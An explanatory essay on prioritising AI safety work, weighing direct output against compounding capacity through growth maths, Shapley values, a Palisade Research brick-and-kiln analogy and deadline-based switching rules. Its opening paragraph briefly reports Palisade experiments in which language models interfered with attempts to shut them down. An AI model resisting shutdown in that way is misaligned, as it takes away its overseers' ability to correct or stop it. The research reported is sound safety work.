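# Judging AI safety projects by compounding returns or by direct output

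## Direct output, capacity and compounding growth

AI safety is the field that works to prevent serious harm from artificial intelligence, whether from systems that act against their makers' intentions or from people who misuse them. Its organisations include non-profits, university groups, government institutes and teams inside AI companies, and they produce different things. Palisade Research, a non-profit that studies dangerous behaviour in AI systems, has published experiments in which language models interfered with attempts to shut them down. MATS is a training programme that pairs new researchers with experienced mentors for a few months. TransformerLens is a free software library that lets researchers inspect the internal activity of a language model. The Future of Humanity Institute, a research centre at Oxford University, gave researchers a place to study large-scale risks, including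 those from AI, from 2005 until 2024.

AI safety projects draw on a limited supply of money and skilled people, so anyone who runs or funds one has to decide how much to put into results now and how much into the capacity to produce more later. A member of Palisade Research has compared this to choosing between making bricks and building kilns.

Direct output is what a project itself delivers towards the goal, such as a paper, a demonstration or a video. Capacity is whatever can produce output later: people, tools, money or institutions. One project can supply both. MATS participants write papers during the programme, and some go on to research careers. Research can also build capacity. In *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* (2014), the philosopher Toby Ord noted that early research can help a young field raise money and attract recruits. It is therefore safer to apply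 the two words to a project's effects than to the project as a whole.

Capacity does not always compound. A software library that makes a hundred researchers 10% faster adds capacity equal to roughly ten extra researchers. But the faster researchers do not improve the library, so the gain stays at about ten.

### Compounding and one-off gains

Compounding is growth in which the amount added each period is proportional to the amount already there. Twice as many researchers recruit twice as many newcomers; twice as much money earns twice as much interest. The formula is

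N(t) = N(0)e^(gt)

where N(0) is the amount at the start, N(t) is the amount after time t, g is the growth rate and e is a constant, about 2.718. The time the quantity takes to double is ln 2 / g, or about 0.69 / g, and it is the same at every size. For something that grows by 20% each year, g is ln 1.2, about 0.18, and the doubling time is 3.8 years. A field on that path needs 3.8 years to go from 10 researchers to 20, and the same 3.8 years to go from 1,000 to 2,000.

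A one-off multiplier, such as the software library, raises output once by a fixed factor and does not lead to further growth. Suppose two organisations each produce 100 units of work a year. One adopts a tool that immediately and permanently doubles its output. The other has no such tool, but its output grows by 20% a year for ten years.

| Year | Output that year, doubled once | Output that year, growing 20% | Total so far, doubled once | Total so far, growing 20% |
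|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 200 | 120 | 200 | 120 |
| 4 | 200 | 207 | 800 | 644 |
| 6 | 200 | 299 | 1,200 | 1,192 |
| 7 | 200 | 358 | 1,400 | 1,550 |
| 10 | 200 | 619 | 2,000 | 3,115 |

From year four, the growing organisation produces more each year than the one that doubled its output once, but its total output doesn't catch up until year seven. By year ten, it produces three times as much a year. If the work is only useful before a date in year five, the doubling was the better investment.

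The table also assumes that growth holds at 20% for the whole decade, which it often does not. Recruitment slows once the people who are easiest to interest have joined. Ord describes an organisation whose fundraising climbs from $10,000 to $1,000,000 a year and then stays there, which over the long run looks more like a single lasting improvement than like growth.

### The reproduction number

When growth comes from people bringing in other people, it can be measured with the reproduction number, R, from epidemiology. R is the average number of new units (such as viewers or researchers) that each unit brings in. If R is 1.5, a hundred researchers bring in 150, who bring in 225, and the growth continues without outside recruitment. If R is 0.5, the hundred bring in 50, who bring in 25, and so on, for a total of 200 including the original hundred.

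In the second case, where R is below 1, each starting unit leads to 1 / (1 − R) units in total, including itself, and then the process stops. This is easy to mistake for compounding. If a training programme's graduates, and the researchers they attract, each bring in half a further researcher on average, the programme's effect doubles. That one-off doubling may be excellent value, but someone has to keep paying for every new cohort.

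R does not measure speed, which also depends on how long each round of recruitment takes. An R of 2 doubles the newcomers every year if a round lasts a year, and every decade if it lasts ten. In *The power of a good idea*, Bettencourt, Cintrón-Arias and colleagues (2005) estimated R for the spread of Feynman diagrams, a pictorial method for calculations in particle physics, among physicists after the Second World War. They went page by page through the main physics journal of each of three countries, counted the authors who used the diagrams, and fitted epidemic models to the counts. The best-fitting model, which allowed for sceptics and a period of apprenticeship, gave a mean R of about 15 in the United States, 25 in the Soviet Union and 65 in Japan.

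Those values are higher than for most diseases, yet the method spread much more slowly than a disease does. In the American estimates, each user won over at most about one newcomer every two years. R was high because the model assumed that users kept doing this for about thirty years. A user would have brought in at most three people in the first six years, so three is the relevant figure for someone with a six-year deadline, rather than the fifteen reached over thirty years.

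The estimate of 15 is also uncertain. Bettencourt and colleagues inferred a thirty-year habit from only six years of American data, and their two simpler models put the American figure at about 7 and about 23. All three estimates are well above 1, so the conclusion that the idea could spread by itself still looks sound. Physics was also expanding quickly at the time, with a steady supply of graduate students who could take up the idea. A field without that supply would run out of recruits sooner at the same R.

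### The shape of returns

How much good a project will do depends on how much it produces, when it produces it, and the shape of returns, meaning how value depends on the total amount produced. *A Theory of the Critical Mass* (Oliver, Marwell and Teixeira, 1985), a sociology paper, showed that this shape matters a great deal when people contribute to a common cause. In one of its examples, a neighbourhood of 1,000 homes will lose its school unless the residents fight the closure, and spending $100,000 on a lawyer guarantees that they win.

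Returns are proportional if every unit adds the same amount of value, as when each $1,000 raises the chance of saving the school by one percentage point. With a threshold, spending achieves nothing until the total reaches a certain level. If the lawyer won't take the case for less than $100,000, $99,000 buys nothing. Economists usually assume an S-shaped curve, which starts flat, steepens, and flattens again as there is less left to gain.

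In another of their examples, residents call city hall about a pothole, and how much each call raises the probability of a repair depends heavily on the district and the number of earlier calls. In a poor district, the first 20 calls bring the probability to 0.01, the next 20 to 0.1, and the 20 after that to 0.9. In a middle-class district, the first call brings it to 0.4 and the sixth to 0.9.

The shape can therefore reverse a ranking. Suppose one project in the poor district will certainly produce 20 calls. A rival project that trains local organisers has a one-in-four chance of producing 60 calls and otherwise produces none, for an average of 15.

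- With proportional returns the certain 20 calls win, 20 against 15.
- With a threshold at 60 calls and none made so far, the certain project is worthless and the gamble has a one-in-four chance of success.
- On the S-shaped curve it depends on where the district already stands. From zero, the certain project adds 0.01 to the probability of a repair and the gamble adds about 0.22 on average. If residents have already made 40 calls, the certain project adds 0.8, and the gamble still adds no more than about 0.22.

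So the argument for building capacity patiently because "small efforts achieve nothing" can be right early on and wrong later, even if the projects don't change. AI safety work could plausibly follow any of these curves. If a method for detecting deception in AI systems is only half finished when developers need it, it may be worth much less than half as much as a finished one. Ten reports of separate software flaws, however, may well be worth about ten times as much as one.

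The shape also affects what anyone can learn from a track record. Côté and Steuwer (2022), in *Better vaguely right than precisely wrong in effective altruism*, criticise charity evaluators who divide past benefits by past costs and expect the next dollar to achieve about as much. They imagine a farmer whose field is full of boulders that each take two people to move. She tries one worker, sees no result, concludes that a second would be equally useless and leaves the boulders there. Their historical example is footbinding in China, which lasted a thousand years and ended within a generation once a large enough minority gave it up. Until then, a campaign against it would have looked like a waste of money if judged by its results. But a campaign that will never succeed has the same record, so a funder cannot tell the two apart from a lack of results alone.

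### Counterfactual impact and shared credit

A project may get credit for a visible success that it did little to bring about. Counterfactual impact is the difference between what happened and what would have happened without the project. The idea is central to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with given resources. In a passage quoted in *Cooperative or Competitive Altruism, and Antisocial Counterfactuals*, the philosopher William MacAskill, one of the movement's founders, says that what matters is whether good gets done, not who does it. A training programme has no counterfactual impact on the size of the field if all its graduates would have become safety researchers just as quickly without it.

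When several people contribute to one result, their counterfactual impacts may not add up to the good they did together. Sempere (2019), in *Shapley values*, describes two donors, Alice and Bob, with $1,000 each. Together they can fund a $2,000 project worth 15 units of good. The project needs both of them, so each has a counterfactual impact of 15, and the sum is twice the good done. If each instead funded a separate project worth 10, they would do 20 units of good in all, but a donor who looks only at personal counterfactual impact would choose the joint project, because 15 is more than 10. The sum can also be too low. Newton and Leibniz both invented calculus, and since either would have done it without the other, each has a counterfactual impact of zero.

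The Shapley value, a rule from game theory, avoids this by giving each contributor the average of what they add over all the orders in which the contributors could have joined. *Shapley values an introductory example* shows the arithmetic with a card game. Three players pool their cards, and the pool scores 50 for two of a kind, 100 for three and 200 for four. A holds two queens and a king, B holds a queen and two kings, and C holds one queen. Together they have four queens and three kings, worth 300.

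Take away A and the score falls by 200. The same goes for B, and without C it falls by 100. These counterfactual impacts add up to 500, for a hand worth 300. The Shapley value comes from going through the six possible orders:

| Order of joining | A adds | B adds | C adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 50 | 150 | 100 |
| A, C, B | 50 | 200 | 50 |
| B, A, C | 150 | 50 | 100 |
| B, C, A | 200 | 50 | 50 |
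| C, A, B | 100 | 200 | 0 |
| C, B, A | 200 | 100 | 0 |
| Average | 125 | 125 | 50 |

In the top row, A starts with a pair of queens, worth 50. B's cards bring the hand to three queens and three kings, worth 200, so they add 150. C's queen brings the queens to four and adds the last 100. The averages in the bottom row must sum to 300.

Sempere recommends that people choose projects by Shapley value, and offers an informal proof that this would maximise the total good if everybody did it. One of Sempere's own examples makes this hard to accept. An organisation has a vacancy worth 100 units, and three equally good applicants have nothing else to do. The organisation's Shapley value is 75 and each applicant's is 8.33. If a training programme produces a fourth, equally good applicant, the newcomer's Shapley value is 5, although the organisation still fills one post and gets 100 units from it.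 If the programme could instead have done separate work worth 4 units, choosing by Shapley value would have led it to train the applicant, and the world would be 4 units worse off.

The Shapley value is also hard to calculate in practice, because it requires a value for every possible group of contributors, which means seven groups for three people and 1,023 for ten. This is why Côté and Steuwer accept it in principle but think that donors never have the information to use it. The result also depends on who counts as one contributor. In another of Sempere's examples, a charity sends reminders that lead 500,000 more people to get vaccinated through a government scheme. The charity's share is 250,000 if the government counts as a single contributor, and about 45,000 if it counts as ten agencies that are all necessary.

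Counterfactual impact seems the better guide for deciding what to do next, provided that people who can coordinate, as Alice and Bob could, compare their joint options rather than each taking the other's choice as fixed. The Shapley value is more useful afterwards, when several organisations claim the same researcher or paper as their own success and a funder wants the credit to add up to no more than one success.

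## Bricks for a wall: the analogy and its arithmetic

The comparison between bricks and kilns comes from an essay that a member of Palisade Research wrote to a colleague to explain why some projects that excited the rest of the team appealed less to the writer. Palisade does research, science communication and policy work, so the choice between kinds of project comes up within the organisation as well as between organisations.

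In the essay, a wall needs 70 million bricks. Clever architecture might bring the number down to 50 million, but no lower. The wall also needs architects, builders and 50,000 tonnes of mortar, and nobody has those yet either. A team works hard for six months and makes 100,000 bricks. The author considers three things that could happen next:

- Someone, perhaps the team itself, uses the bricks to build kilns, and brick production starts to grow about tenfold a year.
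- Someone starts a fast-growing school for brickmakers, which turns out 1,000 more teams like this one.
- Neither of these happens.

If the bricks are used to build kilns, which make more bricks, the team's work contributes to a compounding process. The author thinks this could be the best thing the team ever does, because it removes one of the obstacles to having more than enough bricks.

If a school opens, the team's work is downstream of an exponential, because the school will soon make far more bricks than the team. (According to a footnote, "lateral" would be more accurate, unless the school also trained the team.) The team's 100,000 bricks make no difference if the school succeeds, because the builders will have bricks to spare, or if it fails, because they will be tens of millions short. Nor do they make a difference without a school or kilns, since they are far too few for a wall.

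The case against making bricks for the wall is that they go to waste whether or not brickmaking takes off. It fails only if everyone else's bricks come to just under 70 million, because the team's 100,000 would then determine whether the wall went up. The author considers this very improbable, and some arithmetic can show how improbable.

### A 700-fold gap

Seventy million is 700 times 100,000. A single team that kept making 100,000 bricks every six months would need 350 years.

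Kilns could shorten this. Suppose a kiln takes 10,000 bricks to build, fires 100,000 bricks in a year and then falls apart. The team's 100,000 bricks make ten kilns, which fire a million bricks in the first year. Those bricks make 100 kilns, which fire 10 million in the second year, and the next 1,000 kilns fire 100 million in the third. Each kiln supplies the bricks for ten more, so the reproduction number is 10, and each round takes a year.

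The growth rate matters enormously. The table starts from the team's own pace of 200,000 bricks a year.

| Growth in yearly output | Time for output to rise 700-fold | Time to make 70 million bricks in total |
|---|---|---|
| None | Never | 350 years |
| 25% a year | 29 years | 20 years |
| Doubling every year | 9.5 years | 7.9 years |
| Tenfold every year | 2.8 years | 2.9 years |

With slow growth, the total reaches 70 million bricks well before yearly output has risen 700-fold, because each year's bricks add to the total. Even so, growth of 25% a year is too slow for anyone who needs the wall within a decade. A clever design that needs only 50 million bricks would still take too long at that rate, since it saves only about a year and a half out of twenty. At tenfold growth, it saves less than two months.

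Anything that spreads from person to person is also unlikely to grow tenfold every year. Even the use of Feynman diagrams could not have grown by more than about 65% a year in the United States, where each user brought in at most one newcomer every two years or so. At that rate, a 700-fold rise takes 13 years. A project can therefore lead to real exponential growth and still help little if the growth is slow and the deadline is near.

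### How likely is a near miss?

The chance of a near miss depends on what people expect the final total to be. Suppose they have very little idea, and think that everyone else's bricks could come to anything from 100,000 to 10 billion, with each order of magnitude equally likely. A total between 100,000 and 1 million then has a 20% chance, and so does a total between 1 billion and 10 billion. Statisticians call this a log-uniform distribution. The chance that the total lands between any two values a and b in the range is

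ln(b/a) / ln(10,000,000,000 / 100,000)

The denominator is about 11.5. On these assumptions, the others have a 43% chance of making at least 70 million bricks. The team's 100,000 bricks are decisive only if the others make between 69.9 million and 70 million. The chance of that is 0.00143 / 11.5, or about 0.012% (1 in 8,000).

The author is right that a near miss is improbable. The chance that the total falls in the last 10% before the target, between 63 million and 70 million, is less than 1%. But the team's bricks count for so little mainly because there are so few of them. Its 100,000 bricks are one seven-hundredth of the 70 million needed, so a naive estimate would credit the team with one seven-hundredth of a wall. Allowing for the all-or-nothing threshold divides that by a further 11.5.

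A 1-in-8,000 chance can also be worth having. If the wall would save a million lives, the team's six months of brickmaking would save about 124 lives on average. Anyone arguing against making the bricks therefore has to show that the team could do something better.

The estimate is not very sensitive to the exact range. If the range covered ten orders of magnitude instead of five, with the target still inside it, the chance would only halve. Whether the possible totals are spread out at all matters much more. If people already knew that the others would make between 50 million and 100 million bricks, the extra 100,000 would have about a 1 in 485 chance of being decisive, which is higher than the naive share of 1 in 700.

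Fast growth is one reason to expect a wide spread. Suppose the number of bricks grows tenfold a year, and the work has to stop at a time equally likely to fall anywhere in a five-year period. The total at that time then has a log-uniform distribution covering five orders of magnitude, as in the calculation above. Going from 69.9 million bricks to 70 million takes about five and a half hours, so the team's bricks are decisive only if the work stops within those hours.

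At a slower growth rate of 25% a year, the same increase takes more than two days, and five years of growth only triples the total. If the target lies within that threefold range, the team's bricks are decisive about 1 time in 780, which is almost the naive share. The claim that near misses hardly ever happen therefore depends on fast growth, and it is much weaker for a field that grows by a quarter each year and already has a good part of what it needs.

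The school in the essay is closer to narrowly missing its target than the author suggests. A thousand teams that each make 100,000 bricks produce 100 million, only 43% above the target. If the school trained 690 teams and each worked for one six-month period, the wall would be about a million bricks short. But people probably wouldn't abandon a wall because it lacked the last million bricks. The teams could work for another week, or the architects could make the wall slightly thinner. This supports the author's view that the team's bricks would seldom determine whether the wall was finished, though they would save somebody else some work.

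### What kiln work has to achieve

If the team's bricks have a 0.012% chance of being decisive in the wall, kiln work is the better choice whenever it raises the chance of success by more than 0.012 percentage points, for example from 43.10% to 43.12%. If output grows tenfold a year and there are five years of uncertainty about the deadline, bringing the whole process forward by five and a half hours is enough to pass that threshold. A month's head start would raise the chance of success by about 1.7 percentage points, more than a hundred times the gain from putting the bricks in the wall.

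The size of the head start depends on how many bricks are already going into kilns. If the kiln builders have none, the whole process depends on the team's 100,000. If they already have 100,000, the team doubles their stock and brings everything forward by about three and a half months. If they have 10 million, the team adds 1% and brings everything forward by a day and a half.

All of these gains are larger than the gain from putting the bricks into the wall. In this simple model, giving bricks to the kiln builders remains better until they have 70 million of their own. That can't be the only consideration, because the wall never gets built if every brick goes into another kiln. The deadline determines when to switch. But the model shows why early contributions to a compounding process can be so valuable, and why the same contribution is worth much less a few years later.

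The bar is low, but nobody can measure a change of 0.012 percentage points in the chance of success. A team that makes bricks can count them, while a team that works on kilns has to judge whether its kilns will be adopted, and that judgement could easily be wrong by far more than this margin. The effect could even be negative, for example if a poorly designed kiln takes skilled builders away from a better one. So the arithmetic favours kiln work if it has a real chance of speeding up growth, but it doesn't show whether a particular project has that chance.

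### When part of a wall has value

All of this assumes that 69.9 million bricks are worth nothing. The author does allow for "a very inadequate wall", and a partial solution to many problems is worth having. Suppose instead that value is proportional to the number of bricks up to 70 million, and further bricks add nothing.

The team's bricks are now worth 1/700 of a wall if the others fall short. Under the same log-uniform assumption, the chance of that is 57%, so the bricks are worth on average 57% of 1/700, or about 0.08% of a wall. That is six or seven times their value with a strict threshold.

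We can compare kiln work on the same terms if we assume that it raises the final total by a fixed percentage, whatever that total is. The last column of the table gives the percentage at which kiln work matches 100,000 bricks for the wall.

| Shape of returns | Average value of 100,000 extra bricks | Rise in the final total that kiln work must bring about |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing below 70 million, a full wall above | 0.012% of a wall | 0.14% |
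| Proportional up to 70 million, nothing more after that | 0.081% of a wall | 0.94% |
| Proportional without limit | 0.143% of a wall | 0.012% |

The bar for kiln work is highest in the middle row, because a partial wall has value there but bricks beyond a full wall add nothing. It is lowest in the bottom row, where every brick adds the same value, even if the kilns fire billions. That row doesn't suit a wall, but it might suit a problem so large that extra work always helps.

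In all three rows, kiln work is the better choice if it raises the final total by as little as 1%. The preference for supporting growth therefore doesn't depend on a threshold, as long as the growth is real. The conclusion that the team's bricks are wasted if a school is about to make bricks cheap doesn't depend on a threshold either, but it does require a point at which more bricks stop being useful.

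The threshold matters most if growth never starts. In that case, the team's bricks are worthless under a strict threshold, but if value is proportional, they are worth one seven-hundredth of a wall, which could be a respectable result for one team. Someone who thinks growth is unlikely and partial progress counts has good reason to keep making bricks.

The threshold also matters for long shots. Suppose kiln work has a 1-in-5,000 chance of turning a complete failure into a complete wall, which is worth 0.02% of a wall on average. This beats brickmaking if there is a threshold, but is worth only about a quarter as much as brickmaking if value is proportional. A 1-in-1,000 chance would beat brickmaking in both cases, though only narrowly if value is proportional.

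A blurred threshold gives about the same answer as a sharp one. If the wall is useless below 50 million bricks, as the essay assumes, and improves steadily from there to 70 million, the extra bricks are worth about 0.015% of a wall. They are more likely to make some difference than they would be with a sharp threshold, but the difference is smaller.

The practical question for an AI safety organisation is therefore how much risk the field would remove if it produced much less research than it hoped to. The essay's reasoning holds up well if a tenth of the intended research would remove almost none of the risk, but if it would remove about a tenth, the case for steadily producing papers is much stronger than the essay allows.

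### When early output feeds growth

Bricks don't become an investment just because kilns are made of bricks. For the team's output to be worth more as a source of growth than as part of the wall, four conditions have to hold:

- Somebody actually uses the bricks to build kilns.
- Bricks are what the kiln builders are short of.
- The kilns can multiply quickly enough to reach 70 million bricks before the deadline.
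- The wall would not have had enough bricks anyway.

The essay treats the first of these as essential. The team achieves something only if it starts a process that will produce enough bricks, and the 100,000 bricks matter only as an input to that process. A research paper meets the condition if other researchers use its method to produce further work, but not if they only read it and agree with it.

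The condition about shortages is easier to overlook. If the kiln builders have plenty of bricks but lack clay or people who know how to run a kiln, another 100,000 bricks won't speed them up. The bottleneck can also change as the process expands, so a contribution that was essential in the first year may be useless in the third.

The last condition depends on other people's plans. If several groups are about to build kilns and any one of them would be enough, joining them adds very little, however impressive the growth turns out to be. The team would do better to start early on the mortar, because something other than bricks will delay the wall once bricks are plentiful.

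*Compounding Resource X*, a related essay that the brick essay links to, suggests looking for a resource that compounds over time, and adds the requirement that having a lot of it is enough to win. The essay credits this idea to Anna Salamon. One example is control of the centre of a chessboard, which tends to bring more control of the centre, and a player with enough of it usually wins.

The essay also gives an example similar to the 700-fold gap. Someone who has 10 units of a resource and needs 1,000,000 within ten years could gain 100,000 a year without any compounding. But people who start with very little can seldom do that, so in practice they need compounding growth, and their stock has to more than triple every year.

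A resource can compound without being enough to solve the problem. *Compounding Resource X* gives two examples from effective altruism, the number of committed members and the money available to them. Both compound, but the author thinks that neither is enough to prevent a disaster from AI, and that increasing them without a plan could do harm. New members with no clear work to do may start competing for status, and money may attract people who take advantage of funders' inability to judge projects. The author calls the essay a rough sketch, and its claims about these dangers rest on judgement rather than measurement. But it is hard to dispute the basic point that producing more of a resource doesn't help if it is unsuited to the task, just as building more kilns doesn't help if their bricks are too soft for a wall.

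The four conditions all have to hold at once, so their probabilities multiply. Suppose the team guesses as follows:

- There is a 20% chance that kiln builders use the bricks.
- If they do, there is a 5% chance that they would otherwise have stalled.
- If they would have stalled, there is a 10% chance that the rescued kilns reach the target in time.
- If they reach it, there is a 50% chance that nobody else would have supplied the wall.

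Together these give 0.05%, or 1 in 2,000. That is four times the value of putting the bricks into a wall with a strict threshold, but less than the 0.08% they are worth if returns are proportional.

Small errors in the guesses have a large effect on the product. If each of the four is twice as high as it should be, the true figure is 16 times lower, about 0.003%, and the bricks belong in the wall whichever shape is right. People easily make errors of that size when they assess a project they already like, so the fourfold advantage in the example is rather weak evidence for kilns. A hundredfold advantage would be much harder to overturn.

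### Shared credit and respect for direct work

The author doesn't expect Palisade to start an exponential process on its own. The author would consider it a "massive win" for Palisade to have a reasonable Shapley value in a process that might or might not have succeeded without it. If the process looks certain to succeed anyway, the author would instead work on a part of the problem that is in more trouble.

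These two remarks rely on different measures of credit, which can conflict, as they did for the applicants competing for one vacancy. If three groups are ready to build kilns and one is enough, each has a Shapley value of a third of the wall, but a group adds nothing by joining if the other two go ahead. The author's rule about leaving certain successes alone gives the right answer here.

The essay is also stricter with brickmakers than with kiln builders. Suppose 1,000 teams each make 100,000 bricks for a wall that needs only 700. The wall would have gone up without any one team, so each has a counterfactual impact of zero, and the author would therefore call its work misallocated. Yet each team's Shapley value, its share of the credit, is one thousandth of a wall. It is odd to accept a share of the credit as enough for people who contribute to growth but ignore it for people who make bricks.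 If counterfactual impact should decide what brickmakers do next, it should also decide what kiln builders do.

A related objection is that teams could coordinate. If 700 teams each decide that their own 100,000 bricks are too few to matter, the wall won't get built, even though they could build it without any kilns or schools by all agreeing to make bricks for six months. The essay's argument assumes that 700 such teams don't exist or can't make that agreement. This seems a fair assumption for a small field facing a very large problem, but it would be a poor one for a government that could hire all 700 teams at once.

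The author calls making bricks noble, salutes everyone who contributes what they can, and presents the search for compounding processes as a personal way of choosing projects, not as an attack on people who make bricks. The author also claims no special understanding of how ideas spread, and leaves open whether Palisade's first YouTube video might start a compounding process.

That openness makes the standard harder to apply. The author would back projects that are "plausibly, but not definitely" upstream of an exponential, and almost any project can meet that description if its supporters are imaginative enough. For example, a paper might inspire a student who later founds an institute. The four conditions narrow the choice because supporters must identify who will use the output, what those people lack now and how quickly they could grow. A team that can name someone waiting for its output,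 like a kiln builder waiting for bricks, has a much better case than one that only hopes such a person will come along.

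## How long to build capacity when there is a deadline

How long to keep building kilns before switching to bricks depends on how fast kilns multiply and how much time is left.

Economists know this problem as how to divide a country's output between consumption and investment. Dobell and Ho's *Optimal Investment Policy* (1967) presented it to engineers as an exercise in control theory, the mathematics of steering a system over time. The kiln version needs only a little calculus.

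### The switching rule

A simple model has one kiln at the start and a deadline T years away. At any moment, a kiln can either make bricks or help make more kilns. One kiln making bricks for a year produces one unit, a kiln-year of bricks. If all the kilns help make more kilns, their number grows at rate g, so there are e^(gs) of them after s years. Only bricks made by time T count.

Suppose the builders make nothing but kilns until time s and nothing but bricks after that. Their total is the number of kilns multiplied by the time left:

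B(s) = (T − s)e^(gs)

A later switch means more kilns but less time to use them. The derivative of B(s) is e^(gs)(g(T − s) − 1), which is positive while more than 1/g years remain and negative afterwards. The best time to switch is therefore

s = T − 1/g

and the total is then e^(gT − 1)/g. If gT is less than 1, the derivative is negative from the start, and the builders should make bricks from the first day, for a total of T.

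Splitting the kilns between the two jobs doesn't help. At time t, a kiln can make either one unit of bricks a year or g new kilns a year, and each new kiln can make bricks for the remaining T − t years. Making new kilns is worth more whenever g(T − t) is above 1. The comparison is the same for every kiln, so they should all switch to making bricks together.

The time to reserve for making bricks, 1/g, is about 1.44 doubling times, or five months if kilns multiply tenfold a year, as in the brick essay. With g = 1 and five years to go, the builders switch to bricks after year four, when they have 54.6 kilns, and make 54.6 units of bricks in the final year. They would have made 5 units if they had never built more kilns. With g = 0.2 and ten years to go, they make no bricks for the first five years, switch when they have 2.7 kilns, and end up with 13.6 units instead of 10, a gain of 36%.

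The next table gives the best plan's total as a multiple of what the builders would get by making bricks throughout. Growth is the yearly increase when everyone works on capacity.

| Growth | Time to reserve for bricks | 5-year deadline | 10-year deadline | 20-year deadline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% a year | 10.5 years | No gain | No gain | 1.3 |
| 25% a year | 4.5 years | 1.01 | 1.5 | 7.1 |
| Doubling every year | 1.4 years | 3.4 | 54 | 28,000 |

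If capacity grows 10% a year, a group with a ten-year deadline should never spend time building it. At 25% a year with a five-year deadline, building capacity gains so little that any setback would cancel the gain. The 28,000 in the corner of the table is a reason to doubt the model, because reaching it would require growing from 100 researchers to 39 million.

### Planning for the wrong year

Following the rule can leave the builders with no output if the deadline comes earlier than they planned. If g = 1 and they plan for year five, but the deadline falls in year three, they have twenty kilns and no bricks. A single kiln making bricks from the start would have produced 3 units.

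| Plan | Bricks if the deadline is year 3 | Bricks if the deadline is year 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Make bricks throughout | 3 | 5 |
| Switch after year 2 | 7.4 | 22.2 |
| Switch after year 4 | 0 | 54.6 |

A project that switches early to meet a year-three deadline loses more than half of its possible output if the deadline turns out to be year five, while one that switches late, planning for year five, loses all of it if the deadline is year three. If the two dates are equally likely, switching late still has the higher average output, 27.3 against 14.8, and it remains better until the chance of a year-three deadline reaches about four in five.

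Whether to compare the plans by their average depends on the shape of returns. If the wall needs 7 units, the early switch succeeds on either date, while the late switch succeeds only half the time. If it needs 50 units, only the late switch has any chance.

The shape of returns affects how long to build capacity only when the deadline is uncertain. If the date is known, the plan that makes the most bricks by then is at least as good as any other, whether value rises in proportion to the number of bricks, flattens out or jumps at a threshold.

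### A deadline that could fall in any year

A simple model of an uncertain deadline is a constant hazard h, the yearly rate at which the deadline arrives given that it hasn't arrived yet. The chance that it hasn't arrived after t years is e^(−ht), and the average wait is 1/h years.

A kiln can now make either one unit of bricks a year or g new kilns a year, each with an expected 1/h years of use. A year spent making kilns therefore yields an expected g/h units of bricks, compared with one unit from a year spent making bricks. The builders should make kilns if g exceeds h, and bricks if it doesn't.

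Under a constant hazard, the expected time left is the same every year, so if building is better today, it will be better next year too. The expected total from switching at time s is e^((g − h)s)/h, which keeps rising as s gets larger, yet builders who never switch make no bricks. Sempere (2020), in *Labor, Capital, and the Optimal Growth of Social Movements*, calls such cases "Satan's apple" scenarios, after a puzzle discussed by the philosophers Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne, who advise picking some large finite number and stopping there.

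Real growth slows down, which gives a less arbitrary way to decide when to switch. If g falls over time while h stays the same, the builders should switch to direct work when g has fallen to h. As Cotton-Barratt observed in *How valuable is movement growth?* (2015), recruiting for a movement can't always be better than direct work, so the question is when it stops being better.

A last possible date also solves the problem. If the deadline has a hazard of h each year and is certain to arrive by T, the time to reserve for direct output is −ln(1 − h/g)/h, which approaches the 1/g found earlier as h approaches zero. With g = 0.2, a hazard of 4.5% lengthens the reserved period from 5 years to 5.7. A hazard of 17% lengthens it to more than 11 years, so a group with a ten-year horizon shouldn't build capacity at all.

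### What the rule leaves out

Unlike the kilns in the model, new researchers aren't fully productive from the day they arrive. If training takes two years, the last cohort has to start two years earlier than the rule implies. Some organisations also can't switch immediately from building capacity to doing research. People who are good at recruiting or fundraising may be poor researchers, and an institution that has spent five years running courses may lack the skills to do anything else.

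The model also treats building capacity and producing output as mutually exclusive, although a programme like MATS does some of each. Projects that combine the two can be worth starting at times when the strict rule would exclude pure capacity building or pure production.

The case for switching all at once from building capacity to producing output depends on returns within each year being proportional to effort. In a similar problem from University of Oslo lecture notes, students divide a yield between reinvestment and consumption, but the value of consumption is logarithmic, so each doubling adds the same amount. A year without any consumption is then infinitely bad, so the best plan includes some consumption every year. AI safety does not need output every year, but a field may struggle to use ten years' worth of effort in a single year, which is also a reason to start production early.

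The model also leaves out the possibility that outsiders' bricks could finish the wall, that old bricks could crumble before anyone needs them, and that safety work could move the deadline itself, for example by persuading governments to slow AI development. It assumes the builders know from the start what kind of bricks the wall requires.

### Knowing which bricks to make

Ord mainly disputes that last assumption in his 2014 essay on the timing of work against existential risks, meaning risks to humanity's survival or long-term potential. He argues that people are "nearsighted" about time. Someone who spends a decade making self-improving AI safer may find that a different part of AI mattered more, that policy would have done more good, or that mainstream researchers were going to solve the problem anyway. The same effort made closer to the time of the danger would be more likely to address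 what is needed.

Nearsightedness is a reason to delay direct work. Ord sets four considerations against it, each of which makes some kinds of work more valuable early:

- Course setting means finding out that a field is heading the wrong way. A correction is worth more the sooner it comes.
- Self-improvement covers lasting gains in ability that need little upkeep, such as an education or a better-run organisation. People who make them early can use them for longer.
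- Growth is compounding, through investment, fundraising or recruitment.
- Serial depth is the number of steps that have to happen one after another. Nobody can build the tenth floor of a skyscraper before the ninth, however many workers turn up.

Serial depth is the only reason to do direct research early for its own sake, and it is the factor Ord is least sure about. The business examples he knew of suggested a head start of a couple of years at most.

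Ord thinks it "quite plausible" that specific research done now has less than a tenth of the expected value of the same research done later, and that work on growth or direction could produce ten times as much value. He suggests that an early hour of movement building could well produce a hundred later hours. He doesn't derive any of these figures. If the effect of an hour grew by 20% a year, the hundredfold increase would take about 25 years.

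Ord thought there was roughly that much time left. He cites a survey of 174 experts whose median estimate for a 50% chance of human-level AI was 2040, or 2050 among the most prominent researchers, which left 25 to 35 years. With growth of 20% a year, the switching rule reserves the last five and a half years for direct work, so following it in 2014 would also have meant building capacity for two decades or more. The hundredfold return disappears on a shorter horizon, since six years of growth at 20% turns one hour into only three.

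His argument about nearsightedness holds up better. Money, political influence and people with general skills can go wherever the need turns out to be greatest, so a mistake about the danger wastes less than it would with a specialised research programme. He makes exceptions for early research that brings in recruits or shows whether a risk is real. Both are reasons to do some direct work early, because it builds capacity or improves the plan for using it.

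Growing too quickly also has risks. Ord warns that it may change a movement's core values or make the movement more likely to collapse. Counting only how much capacity a movement has built would miss these risks.

### Timelines in 2026

Twelve years later, Ord (2026) returned to the problem in *Broad Timelines*, with a much nearer and less certain deadline. He thinks nobody should hold short or long timelines (estimates of when AI will have transformative effects), because informed people disagree too much and most of them are very unsure themselves. His own median is 2038, and his 80% interval runs from 3 to 100 years.

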